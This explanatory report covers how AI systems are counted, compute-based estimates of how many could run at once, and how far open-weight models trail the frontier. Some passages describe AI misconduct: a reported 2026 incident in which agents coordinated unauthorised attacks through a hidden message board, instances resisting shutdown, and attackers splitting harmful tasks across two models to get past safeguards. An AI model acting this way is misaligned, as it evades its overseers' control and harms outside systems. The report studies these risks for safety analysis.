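# How the number and capability distribution of deployed AI systems affects safety

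## What counts as one AI system, and when is a population of them safe?

A population of AI systems is all the AI systems running in a given setting, such as one company's data centre, a stock market or the whole world. AI safety research has mostly studied whether a single system does what its makers and users want. A smaller body of work studies populations: how many systems run at once, how much their capabilities differ, what share would cause serious harm, and how these quantities change the odds of a disaster.

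The number of deployed AI systems matters because software is cheap to copy. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey of the dangers that arise when AI systems interact, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe that a developer can spread the vast cost of training a system over millions of running copies. Judging how dangerous a million copies are requires first deciding what counts as one system.

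### One model, ten thousand instances

Suppose a company trains one AI model. A model is a single set of weights, the numbers that training fixes and that determine how the system turns an input into an output. The company runs 10,000 copies of the model, each called an instance. Of these, 8,000 only chat with customers. The other 2,000 are agents, which means they have tools such as a web browser and a code terminal, a memory, and a task that takes many steps. The agents work in 400 teams of five, each with one controller that assigns jobs to four subagents, and 100 firms rent four teams each. These figures are invented, but the scale is realistic. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) reports that OpenAI recently ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

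How many AI systems does the company have?

| Unit | Count | Where this count is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | Tracing a flaw that every copy shares |
| Instance | 10,000 | Measuring how much is running |
| Agent | 2,000 | Measuring how much can act on the outside world |
| Team working as one system | 400 | Asking whether a group can enlarge itself |
| Separately controlled actor | 100 firms renting agents | Asking whose interests might clash |
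| Human-equivalent | 50,000, if each instance writes as much code as five programmers | Measuring how much work gets done |

The figure in the last row depends on the task. A human-equivalent is the amount of AI output that matches one human worker on tasks the AI can do, so the same 10,000 instances are equivalent to 50,000 programmers but perhaps to no plumbers.

Published papers differ on what they count as one system. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes an agent as a model inside supporting software that lets it plan, act, observe the result and repeat. It counts every running instance of such a design as a separate agent, because each has its own context. Crawley and Tanaka count a controller and its subagents as one unit when they act as one system. They study whether a population of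 agents can grow by itself, so a member only matters for their purpose if it can help set up further members. The word "instance" is also ambiguous. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on which part of a language model could be an individual, distinguishes the hardware running a model, the model as it runs on one conversation, and the thread, which continues when a service switches models halfway through a conversation.

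How we count AI systems matters in law. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household that lets Anthropic's model Claude improve a slow internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself and calls in other companies' models, and three months later the FBI arrives because one of these systems had used a defence contractor's network. This raises the question of whether the Claudes are one agent or eighteen. To find a responsible human, a court only has to link each action to the person who sent the system, but to deter the systems themselves, it would have to group them by their goals. In the paper's analogy, if Betty cares nothing for her twin Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's crimes will never restrain Betty. But if each twin is content as long as either gets her way, a court has to punish both, as though they were one person.

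Many scholars would keep liability with humans rather than have the law penalize AI systems, but the point about goals also applies to safety. If all 10,000 instances pursue one shared aim, closing a single conversation barely affects that aim. But if the instance in each conversation has its own aim, each of the 10,000 may have a reason to resist being switched off.

### Strong or weak, safe or unsafe

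Most models of AI populations classify each system as strong or weak, and as safe or unsafe. This leaves modellers with only a few numbers to estimate, but both divisions are cruder than they look.

"Strong" usually means a frontier model, one among the most capable available at the time. "Weak" covers the rest, including many open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. But capability is uneven across tasks, or "jagged", as Reid and colleagues put it. Agents do well at programming because a computer can check the output and reveal errors quickly, which gives a clear signal for training. Legal work needs a qualified person to check it, and a long-range plan has no known correct answer to compare it with. The model in the example could therefore be strong at programming but weak at legal work.

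The weights also don't determine how capable an instance is. The same model does more with better supporting software, or when more money is spent on running it. Hammond and colleagues expected that paying for more computation when a model is used would translate much more directly into better performance. Two of the company's 10,000 instances can therefore have identical weights but differ greatly in what they get done.

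Here, an unsafe system is one that would cause serious harm in the setting considered, through its own aims, its errors or its user's intent. The definition is broad because harm has many causes. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the sources of catastrophe into malicious use, competitive pressure to deploy unsafe systems, accidents in organisations, and AI systems that escape control. The number of unsafe instances depends on the source of harm, even when the model's weights are the same. If the company's model has a dangerous aim that shows in every context, all 10,000 instances are unsafe. If the danger comes from users and one instance in a hundred serves a malicious user, 100 are unsafe. If harm requires tools, the 8,000 chat instances don't count as unsafe.

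Safety also depends on whose harm counts and on what people ask the system to do. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, give the example of a program that harms Bob but not Alice, who may well consider it safe. They prove that no algorithm can decide, for every agent, whether it will ever run a dangerous program. Real agents have finite memory and running time, so the question can be decided for them, but in the worst case a tester who can only watch an agent's responses would have to try every possible context. These worst-case results don't rule out estimates. Under a looser standard that the paper discusses, an agent is safe enough if the inputs that lead it to a dangerous request within a set number of steps are rare among the inputs it will actually receive, so the same agent can be safe with one group of customers and unsafe with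 another.

The double sorting gives two summary figures. The unsafe share is the fraction of systems in a population that are unsafe, counting each system equally. The capability-weighted share is the same fraction with each system weighted by its capability. The two agree when unsafe systems are about as capable as the rest. If a population has many unsafe but weak chatbots, the unsafe share is high and the weighted share is low. The opposite happens when the only unsafe systems are a few frontier agents.

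### Four ways from members to outcome

The share of AI systems that are safe doesn't by itself determine whether the population as a whole is safe. That also depends on how the individual systems combine to produce the overall outcome, which can happen in at least four ways.

In some settings, one failure is enough to put everyone at risk, just as one resident who leaves the front door unlocked opens a block of flats to burglars. Hendrycks and colleagues reason this way about dangerous technology in many hands, where "it only takes one individual" to cause devastation, whether through malice or recklessness. If several research groups hold an AI system that could help make bioweapons, the group least worried about the risk can decide for everyone by releasing it. Hendrycks and colleagues also take the chance of an engineered pandemic to be proportional to the number of people with the skills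 and access to make one. That is a fair approximation while each person's own chance of causing one is tiny, but it can't hold for ever-larger numbers of people, because a probability can't exceed one.

Other harms add up across systems, as exhaust fumes from many cars do in a city. Hammond and colleagues warn that minor faults that are tolerable in one system could compound across many. They tested a simple case by having GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, then answer ten factual questions about each version. Correct answers fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. This is worse than simple addition because each rewrite inherited the errors of the one before. Eight separate rewrites of the original would have damaged each article far less.

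Other outcomes depend only on the strongest member. A quiz team gets a question right if its best-informed member knows the answer, and adding a tenth player who knows less than the others doesn't help. Breaking into a well-defended network may work this way if it requires a skill that only the best system has. Bargaining may also work this way. Hammond and colleagues fear that powerful agents will exploit weaker ones, although they allow that a greater number of agents might give the same advantage as greater power.

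Finally, a population may have no effect until it passes a threshold size, just as a committee with a quorum of ten can pass no motion with nine members present. Crawley and Tanaka propose such a threshold for agents that hack into computers to start more agents, with the group shrinking below a critical size and growing above it.

Suppose the company doubles its fleet from 10,000 instances to 20,000. If a single failure is enough to make the fleet unsafe, and each instance has a small, independent chance of failing, the risk roughly doubles. If harms add up, the expected damage doubles. If safety depends only on the most capable instance, nothing changes, because the new instances are copies of the old model. If harm begins at some threshold, the doubling matters only if it takes the fleet past it. People who agree on every fact about the company can still disagree about whether the expansion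 is dangerous because they are using different criteria, and much of the disagreement about AI numbers is of this kind.

The choice of unit also affects whether a population counts as safe. Copies of one model do not fail independently, so 10,000 instances can't be treated as 10,000 separate chances of failure. A flaw in the shared design can recur in every copy, producing what Reid and colleagues describe as correlated failures with no parallel in a workforce of employees who think independently. For such a flaw, the company has something closer to one chance of failure, with the damage multiplied by the number of copies.

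### Safe members, unsafe group

All four rules combine the safety or strength of individual members. But a group can fail even when every member is safe by itself, which is the main lesson of Hammond and colleagues' work for anyone who reasons from shares. They call a system "aligned" if it acts on the values and preferences of its principal, the person or organisation it works for. They argue that even capable, aligned agents with nearly identical objectives can produce disastrous results together. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete in a market may collude.

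A driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues shows how coordination can fail. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull over to the left. A second model described road scenes to both. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations (5%). The specialised pair failed in 31 of 40 (77.5%), although each copy followed the rules it had learned. The sample is small and the models are old, and Hammond and colleagues expect coordination failures to become rarer as agents get better at communicating. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, which arise from the agents' incentives and may get worse as agents become more capable.

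So the number of separate controllers matters. The 100 firms in the example could each rent perfectly obedient agents and still use them to compete with one another for the same customers or computing time. *Worse Together* (2026), a study of teams in which several users each have an agent, found that giving every user a separate agent can itself create coordination problems relevant to safety.

AI systems can combine their abilities as well as their goals. Hammond and colleagues report an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which an attacker split malicious tasks between two models. One was highly capable but seemed safe because it refused harmful requests. The other had its safeguards disabled but seemed safe because it lacked the skill to do much harm. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time at writing code with a security hole, but the two together succeeded 43% of the time.

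*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that two agents can reach a forbidden result together even if neither can reach it alone. This can happen when the result requires two abilities at once and each agent has only one of them. It cannot happen when every step requires only one earlier ability, because one of the agents could then already reach anything the pair could. Franco and Gershenson also prove that individually safe agents can be unsafe as a group. Such proofs rule out any guarantee that safe agents will form a safe group, but only testing can show how often unsafe combinations occur in practice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises companies to test for behaviour that emerges from interaction even when each agent has passed its own evaluation.

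In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case in which advanced AI agents had formed a collective with dangerous goals of its own, and they called the idea speculative. It became less speculative in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Crawley and Tanaka, the agents set up a message board inside OpenAI's infrastructure, shared what they had learned about security holes, and coordinated unauthorised attacks on outside systems. Whether this was a case of safe members forming an unsafe group or of many unsafe members acting at once depends on whether any of them would have attacked alone.

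## How many AI systems can run at once?

A company that has trained a large AI model already has enough computers to run many copies of it. Most estimates of how many AI systems could run at once start from this fact and come down to one division:

number of systems = computing power available ÷ computing power that one system needs

Computing power limits how many AI systems can run at once, just as a workshop with 100 kilowatts of electricity can run at most 20 lathes that draw 5 kilowatts each. The usual unit of computation for AI is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. A computer's speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s.

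The number of AI systems that can run at once is the total computation available divided by the computation each system needs. Both quantities are hard to estimate, because AI companies seldom publish how many chips they have and nobody knows how much computation a future system will need to do a person's job. Estimates for the same year can therefore range from tens of thousands of systems to billions.

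### Copies on the training computers

Suppose the first AI system able to do any remote worker's job takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run. Both figures fall within the wide ranges of Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computation such a system would need by comparing it with the human brain. The computation used for training could run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could also run 300 million copies, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population, for one year.

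The number of copies that could run at once depends on how fast the computers are. If training took 100 days, the computers used for it would be fast enough to run about 1.2 billion copies at once.

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, worked through the sum for a real model, OpenAI's GPT-4:

1. Training took about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, so OpenAI's computers performed about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.
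2. A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of a word. To write one token, it performs about two operations for each of its parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Davidson put GPT-4 at 500 billion parameters, which means 10¹² FLOP per token.
3. Dividing 3 × 10¹⁸ by 10¹² gives 3 million tokens a second.
4. Davidson assumed that a person's writing, speaking and thinking add up to about ten tokens a second, a deliberately generous figure. Dividing by ten gives 300,000 copies working at human pace.

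GPT-4 couldn't do most jobs, so these 300,000 copies matched people in the amount of text they produced and not in its quality.

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text, while generating text takes about two per parameter for each token of output. The computation used to train a model would therefore be enough to generate three tokens for every token of training text, regardless of the model's size. Davidson's figures imply that GPT-4 was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, so its training computation would be enough to generate 30 trillion, or 3 million a second over 115 days.

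Davidson expected the number of copies to grow with each generation because the computation needed to train a model grows faster than the computation needed to run it. If the next model has ten times as many parameters and is trained on ten times as much text, it takes 100 times as much computation to train but only ten times as much to generate a token. The training computers could then run ten times as many copies, or 3 million, and 30 million after one more such generation.

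Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated a higher number in the essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), perhaps 100 million human-equivalents soon after AI matches human workers. He expected better algorithms to offset the extra cost of running larger models, keeping the best model's cost per token about the same each year. He also assumed that people think at 100 tokens a minute, a sixth of the rate Davidson used.

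Other forecasters state the number of copies and their speed separately. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that the resources used to train a powerful model will be able to run millions of instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using only 6% of its computing power. Those copies would do the work of 50 million people if speed were the only constraint, but Amodei notes that slow software or the physical world may also limit a fast system. For example, an agent running a chemistry experiment has to wait as long as a human chemist for the reaction to finish.

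Davidson's and Amodei's estimates, like the example of 300 million copies, assume that the computers used to train a model are then free to run it. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* calls this assumption "irregular" in arguments where the copies are AI researchers working on better AI. Researchers need computers for experiments and for training the next model, which leaves fewer to run copies.

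The assumption can also make the answer too low. A company whose AI can replace highly paid staff earns more from a rented chip than most other customers do, so it can outbid them and run its model far beyond its own data centres. If anyone steals or publishes the weights, the relevant supply is most of the world's suitable computers. Counting a laboratory's own chips is therefore suitable for estimating what it could do next month, but not for estimating how many copies could run if a model spread across the internet.

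### From 20,000 systems to 16 billion

Estimates of how many AI systems can run at once can vary nearly a million-fold depending on the assumed compute needed to run one system. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would require computers that perform about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP/s if it lasted 100 days. The table uses five methods to estimate how many systems those computers could run at once. Methods that need a human rate use reading speed, about 240 words a minute or just over five tokens a second.

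| Assumption about running one system | Systems at once in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Cost per token rises in step with training cost | 20,000 |
| Cost per token stays where it was for GPT-4 | 16 billion |
| One system needs as much computing power as a human brain | 23 million |
| Chips write 100 times more slowly than they did with GPT-4 | 48 million |
| The same, but AI needs 1,000 tokens for each one a person needs | 48,000 |

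The lowest figure comes from GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model. Training it took about 900 billion times as much computation as it uses to write one token. If that ratio never changes, a larger training run would use more computers, but each token would take proportionally more computation, so the number of systems those computers could run at once would stay at about 20,000.

A fixed ratio of 900 billion between the computation for training a model and the computation for generating one token is implausible. Training takes enough computation to generate three tokens for every token of training text, so this ratio means that the model was trained on 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 was. To keep the ratio fixed, developers would have to build ever larger models without training them on more text. By Davidson's figures, GPT-4 had already been trained on about 30 times as much text as GPT-3.

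The 16 billion estimate assumes the opposite, that a token from the best model never gets more expensive. ChatGPT may have had about 26 million daily users in 2024. If each asked 15 questions a day and got 2,000 tokens per reply, OpenAI was producing about 9 million tokens a second. Dividing by human reading speed gives 1.7 million human-equivalents. If computing power for users also grows as fast as computing power for training runs, the population grows by the same factor of nearly 10,000, to 16 billion.

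A third method uses estimates of the brain's computing power instead of counting tokens. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain, given the right software. Dividing 2.3 × 10²² FLOP/s by that figure gives 23 million. This method doesn't require guessing how many words a person thinks, but it assumes that AI software uses arithmetic as efficiently as a brain does, which could be wrong by a large factor in either direction.

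The fourth method estimates the number of systems from the supply of chips. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2023, can generate roughly 256 tokens a second with GPT-4. With a model that has 100 times as many parameters, it might generate 2.56. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, the research group Epoch AI judged that manufacturers could probably supply the equivalent of 100 million H100s for training by 2030, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. Varying only the chip supply across that range changes the estimate from about 10 million systems to about 190 million. Chips that fetch data from memory faster could triple the estimate.

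Davidson's approach, extended to 2030, gives about 54 million AI systems running at reading speed, close to the 48 million estimated from chips. Both calculations assume that the 2030 model will have roughly 100 times as many parameters as GPT-4, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

The five answers differ mainly because they assume different costs per token. The highest and lowest costs in the table differ by a factor of about 800,000, which accounts for the entire gap between populations of 20,000 and 16 billion. The choice of human benchmark matters much less. Davidson's rate of ten tokens a second is about nine times the average typing speed, so switching between them changes the population by the same factor.

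Extra reasoning tokens can matter more than the benchmark. Many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and an agent may try several approaches that fail before it gets a result. If a model needs ten times as many tokens as a person to finish a job, the same chips can replace a tenth as many people. If it needs 1,000 times as many, the chip-based figure falls from 48 million to 48,000. Long reasoning can therefore let AI match human workers sooner while reducing how many such workers the available chips can support at first.

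### Seven million digital workers at OpenAI

Researchers can estimate what a real company could run today by replacing some of these assumptions with measurements. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) did this for OpenAI's GPT-5 in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which estimates how many people OpenAI's computers could match on the tasks that AI can already do.

Epoch AI estimated in two ways how many tokens GPT-5 could produce in a day. For one estimate, it inferred from press reports that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for serving users. Chips that serve a language model spend much of their time waiting for data, so Epoch AI assumed that these reached only 5% to 30% of their top speed, or about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. At 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP per token, that is enough for 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.

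The other estimate started from users. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day, and the researchers assumed an average of 4,000 tokens per message. That makes 16 trillion tokens a day, and customers who reach the model through their own software add perhaps a quarter more, bringing the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion. As a check, Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in a month that summer, or a little over 30 trillion a day.

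The harder step was to decide how many tokens make a day's work. The researchers again used two methods, which gave very different answers.

Epoch AI adopted the figure that people think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. But this assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth exactly as much as a token of human thought.

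The alternative was to count the tokens an AI system uses to complete a task. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has a set of software tasks for which it knows how long a skilled person takes. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such work would need 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would cover a day's work by 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

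The second method counts work done, which is closer to what an employer would want to know. But it has its own bias because it uses only software tasks. In translation, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. Epoch AI therefore combined the methods and estimated a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The figure in the published abstract is "tens of millions", which is inside the interval but above the median.

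Even 7 million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, and far more than the roughly 10,000 people who Epoch AI estimates work at the leading AI laboratories. A company that moved a small part of this AI workforce into AI research could therefore outnumber all its human competitors if AI could do their jobs, but in 2025 AI could do only some of the tasks in those jobs.

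Dividing the same computing power by Carlsmith's figure for the brain gives about 100,000 workers, about 70 times fewer than the median. (Epoch AI's text gives the gap as 500-fold, which doesn't fit these two numbers.) The estimates differ because a brain running all day at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs nearly 10²⁰ operations, whereas GPT-5 needs at most about 10¹⁷ to write 240,000 tokens. Much of a brain's activity goes into seeing, moving and keeping the body alive rather than producing words. The brain-based estimate is too low for jobs that use little of that activity, while the token-based estimate is too high if AI agents turn out to need as much computation for something else, such as watching hours of video.

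### All the chips shipped through 2027

Epoch AI's more recent work covers all the world's chips. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) starts from computer memory, which limits the number of agents in two ways.

An agent that has worked on a task for hours has a long record of what it has read and done. To avoid reprocessing this record at every step, the system stores an intermediate result for each earlier token in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the chip. A chip can therefore run out of memory for more agents while it still has spare computing capacity. High-bandwidth memory is also scarce, and its supply determines how many AI chips manufacturers can build.

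Li and Bye used projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many chips they would supply, in units of Nvidia's GB300. They then multiplied the result by the number of agents one GB300 can serve at once. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model like those behind the programming tools Claude Code and Codex.

The number of AI agents that a given set of chips can run at once depends on which model the agents use. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives 33 million to 171 million agents for frontier models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports 30 million to 60 million for Claude Fable 5, an expensive model from Anthropic. The same chips could support about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model.

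An agent that runs continuously works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as many as a full-time employee on 40 hours. In hours worked, 33 million to 171 million frontier agents are therefore equivalent to roughly 140 million to 720 million full-time workers, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. The 1.9 billion cheaper agents are equivalent to about 8 billion workers, roughly the population of the world.

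These figures differ from the 7 million for OpenAI in both scope and how they define a worker. They cover every company's chips and include two more years of production. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate counted tokens, so an agent that wrote 20 times as fast as another counted for 20 times as much. Li and Bye count hours, so an agent is worth 4.2 employees regardless of its speed or ability. Their figure could be too low for tasks where speed matters and much too high where agents keep making mistakes that a person has to fix.

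An estimate based on electricity suggests a similar scale. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a study of the physical limits on AI, starts from a projection that AI in the United States will use 326 terawatt-hours in 2028. It calculates that, at early-2026 efficiency, this much electricity could produce 6.5 × 10¹⁷ tokens a year, or 225,000 a day for each person in the world. Epoch AI equates a day of human thought with 240,000 tokens, so this would be nearly one digital worker per person. If a day's work instead takes the 0.8 million to 8 million tokens that GPT-5 needed for a day of METR's tasks, the electricity would support between 220 million and 2.2 billion workers.

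All these estimates go out of date quickly. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Capacity to run agents has recently grown faster. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares all the chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold up to the same quarter of 2026, and finds that their capacity to serve agents grew 4.6-fold, while their top speed at low-precision arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold.

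The difference comes from the design of newer chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the finding, describes the workload behind it, in which each request comes with 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new ones. Memory and the connections between chips therefore matter as much as arithmetic. On this workload, one GB300 does the work of eight of Nvidia's older H200s, although its advantage in raw arithmetic is far smaller.

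The calculated capacity rests on optimistic assumptions about software. When Epoch AI checked it against the Chinese model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half of what the calculation predicted. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, since Nvidia's next generation of chips should improve on the GB300 by a factor of only about 2.2. However, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues cite Epoch AI's forecast that the number of AI chips worldwide will rise from about 20 million in August 2026 to about 200 million by the end of 2028.

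### Capacity is not use

Even if hundreds of millions of agents could run at once, it is unclear whether customers would want that many. Li and Bye calculate that selling only 20% of the available computing power to paying users at current prices would bring in between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold each year, as it has recently, it will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Customers would therefore not pay for most of those agents unless demand grows faster or prices fall.

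Agents will probably get cheaper. Stewart cites Roodman and Emberson's finding that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has dropped about 13-fold a year. Lower prices may attract more customers. They also mean that a given revenue corresponds to many more agents, which makes it hard to estimate the number of agents from company accounts.

Developers will also need some of the chips for training and experiments rather than for running customers' agents, and no chip can be used until there is a data centre with enough electricity to run it. The laboratories with the strongest models don't control most of the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025.

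Measurements of actual use are harder to find than estimates of capacity, and they also have problems. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models. People typing their own requests used 1.4 trillion. But more than 85% of the agents' tokens were stored text that they were rereading, so counting every token as a new thought would overestimate the number of digital workers more than sixfold. OpenRouter is also only one platform, and it has to guess from patterns of activity which accounts belong to agents.

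Adding up human-equivalents can also overstate how much work AI systems can do together. A thousand programmers can't finish a program in a thousandth of the time one would take, because someone has to divide the work and fit the pieces together. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that this problem may hold back even millions of virtual researchers. Ten million agents can do the work of ten million people when they are answering separate customers, but may do much less when they are all working on one scientific problem.

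These calculations don't show what share of agents would be unsafe, which has to be estimated separately because safe and unsafe agents use the same amount of compute. If, for illustration, one agent in a million is unsafe, the chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 unsafe agents if they all ran frontier models, or about 1,900 if they all ran DeepSeek V4 Pro. The DeepSeek agents would be more numerous but less capable, so we can't tell from the counts alone which group could do more harm.

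## How many AI systems are at the frontier, and how many are behind it?

Hundreds of millions of agents may soon be able to run at once, but they won't all be equally capable. No register lists the world's AI systems by ability, so researchers rely on indirect measures. They count the models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, measure how many months open-weight models trail the best closed ones (those available only through a service the developer controls), and estimate who uses AI chips.

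### Counting models by training computation

Training compute is a convenient measure for regulators because developers know roughly how much a training run will use before they start it. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose systemic risks. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many models will pass a higher threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP. The first model in Epoch's records to pass it was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025.

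To make the projection, Epoch AI estimated the size of each year's largest training run from trends in spending, chip prices and the length of runs. It assumed that the sizes of other training runs, relative to the largest, would be spread much as they were from 2010 to 2024, with a few near the top and many far below. It then drew a sample of models from that distribution for each year and counted those above the threshold.

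| Scenario | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | New models in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment levels off | 10 | 61 | 3 |
| Past trends continue | 30 | 235 | 11 |
| Investment booms and spreads to more developers | 80 | 528 | 56 |

If past trends continue, the number of models above the fixed threshold will grow about eightfold in three years, while the number near the leader will stay small. Similarly, a running club's list of everyone who has ever finished a marathon in under three hours can only get longer, but the number of people who finish within ten minutes of each year's winner may hardly change.

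In the middle scenario, the computation used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, or about tenfold every 18 months. A model that sets the record today will therefore have used only about a tenth as much computation as the leader 18 months from now. If the largest run takes 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, a model that just passes 10²⁶ FLOP will have used about 1/2,000 as much as the leader.

Which count is more useful depends on the harm. If a certain level of skill is enough to help someone make a bioweapon, that skill stays dangerous after better models appear, so it makes sense to count the systems above a fixed threshold. If the danger is that one system outclasses everything that could stop it, the number of other systems close to the leader matters more.

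Both counts use computation as a stand-in for capability, and it can be a poor one. Epoch AI also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one number. In its data from May 2026, xAI's Grok 4 scores 147 and took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released about six months later, scores 148 and took roughly 1/86 as much computation. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150 with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a 10²⁶ threshold would include Grok 4 but not GPT-5. Epoch AI labels its computation estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and it has none for many recent closed models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

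The projection also leaves out many models. It covers only "notable" ones, such as those that set records or attract many citations. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably been trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable. The projection also counts a model and its later variants as one. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by training its earlier model V3 further, so R1 doesn't add to the total, even though the extra training changed what the model could do.

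### Months behind the leader

A capability lag compares what models can do rather than what went into them. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the world's best model was not clearly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

"Not clearly better" is a generous standard. Test scores are noisy, so Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher score outright increases the lag from four months to six.

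More recent figures are similar. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. These figures are for a single day. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, then drops suddenly.

The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the number of hours a skilled human would need. By this measure, open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind closed models, whose task length doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5)). If progress became twice as fast and the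 lag stayed at 4.4 months, they would handle tasks about three times as long.

Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, also calculates that the length of tasks open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. Epoch AI's longer record gives little support for this projection, since the average lag was three months between January 2023 and October 2025 and then rose to four.

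All these lags describe the best open-weight model, and most open-weight models are much worse. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a website, tracks 324 open-weight models. Only 23 of them beat every earlier open-weight model when they came out, and the other 301 were already behind the best one.

Many people who can download the best model can't run it. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the weights of Kimi K3 are about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a setup of 64 or more AI chips to serve it. The best open-weight model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top of the index that Mozilla uses, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card match the frontier within a year. The lag is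 therefore a few months for someone with a data centre and up to a year for someone with a gaming computer.

### Why the lag is longer for hacking

On computer security, the gap is about twice Raschka's figure of 93 days. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of security tests, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The difference between the two figures comes partly from the kind of task and partly from timing, because Epoch AI published its figure in October and Raschka's calculation includes a model released later.

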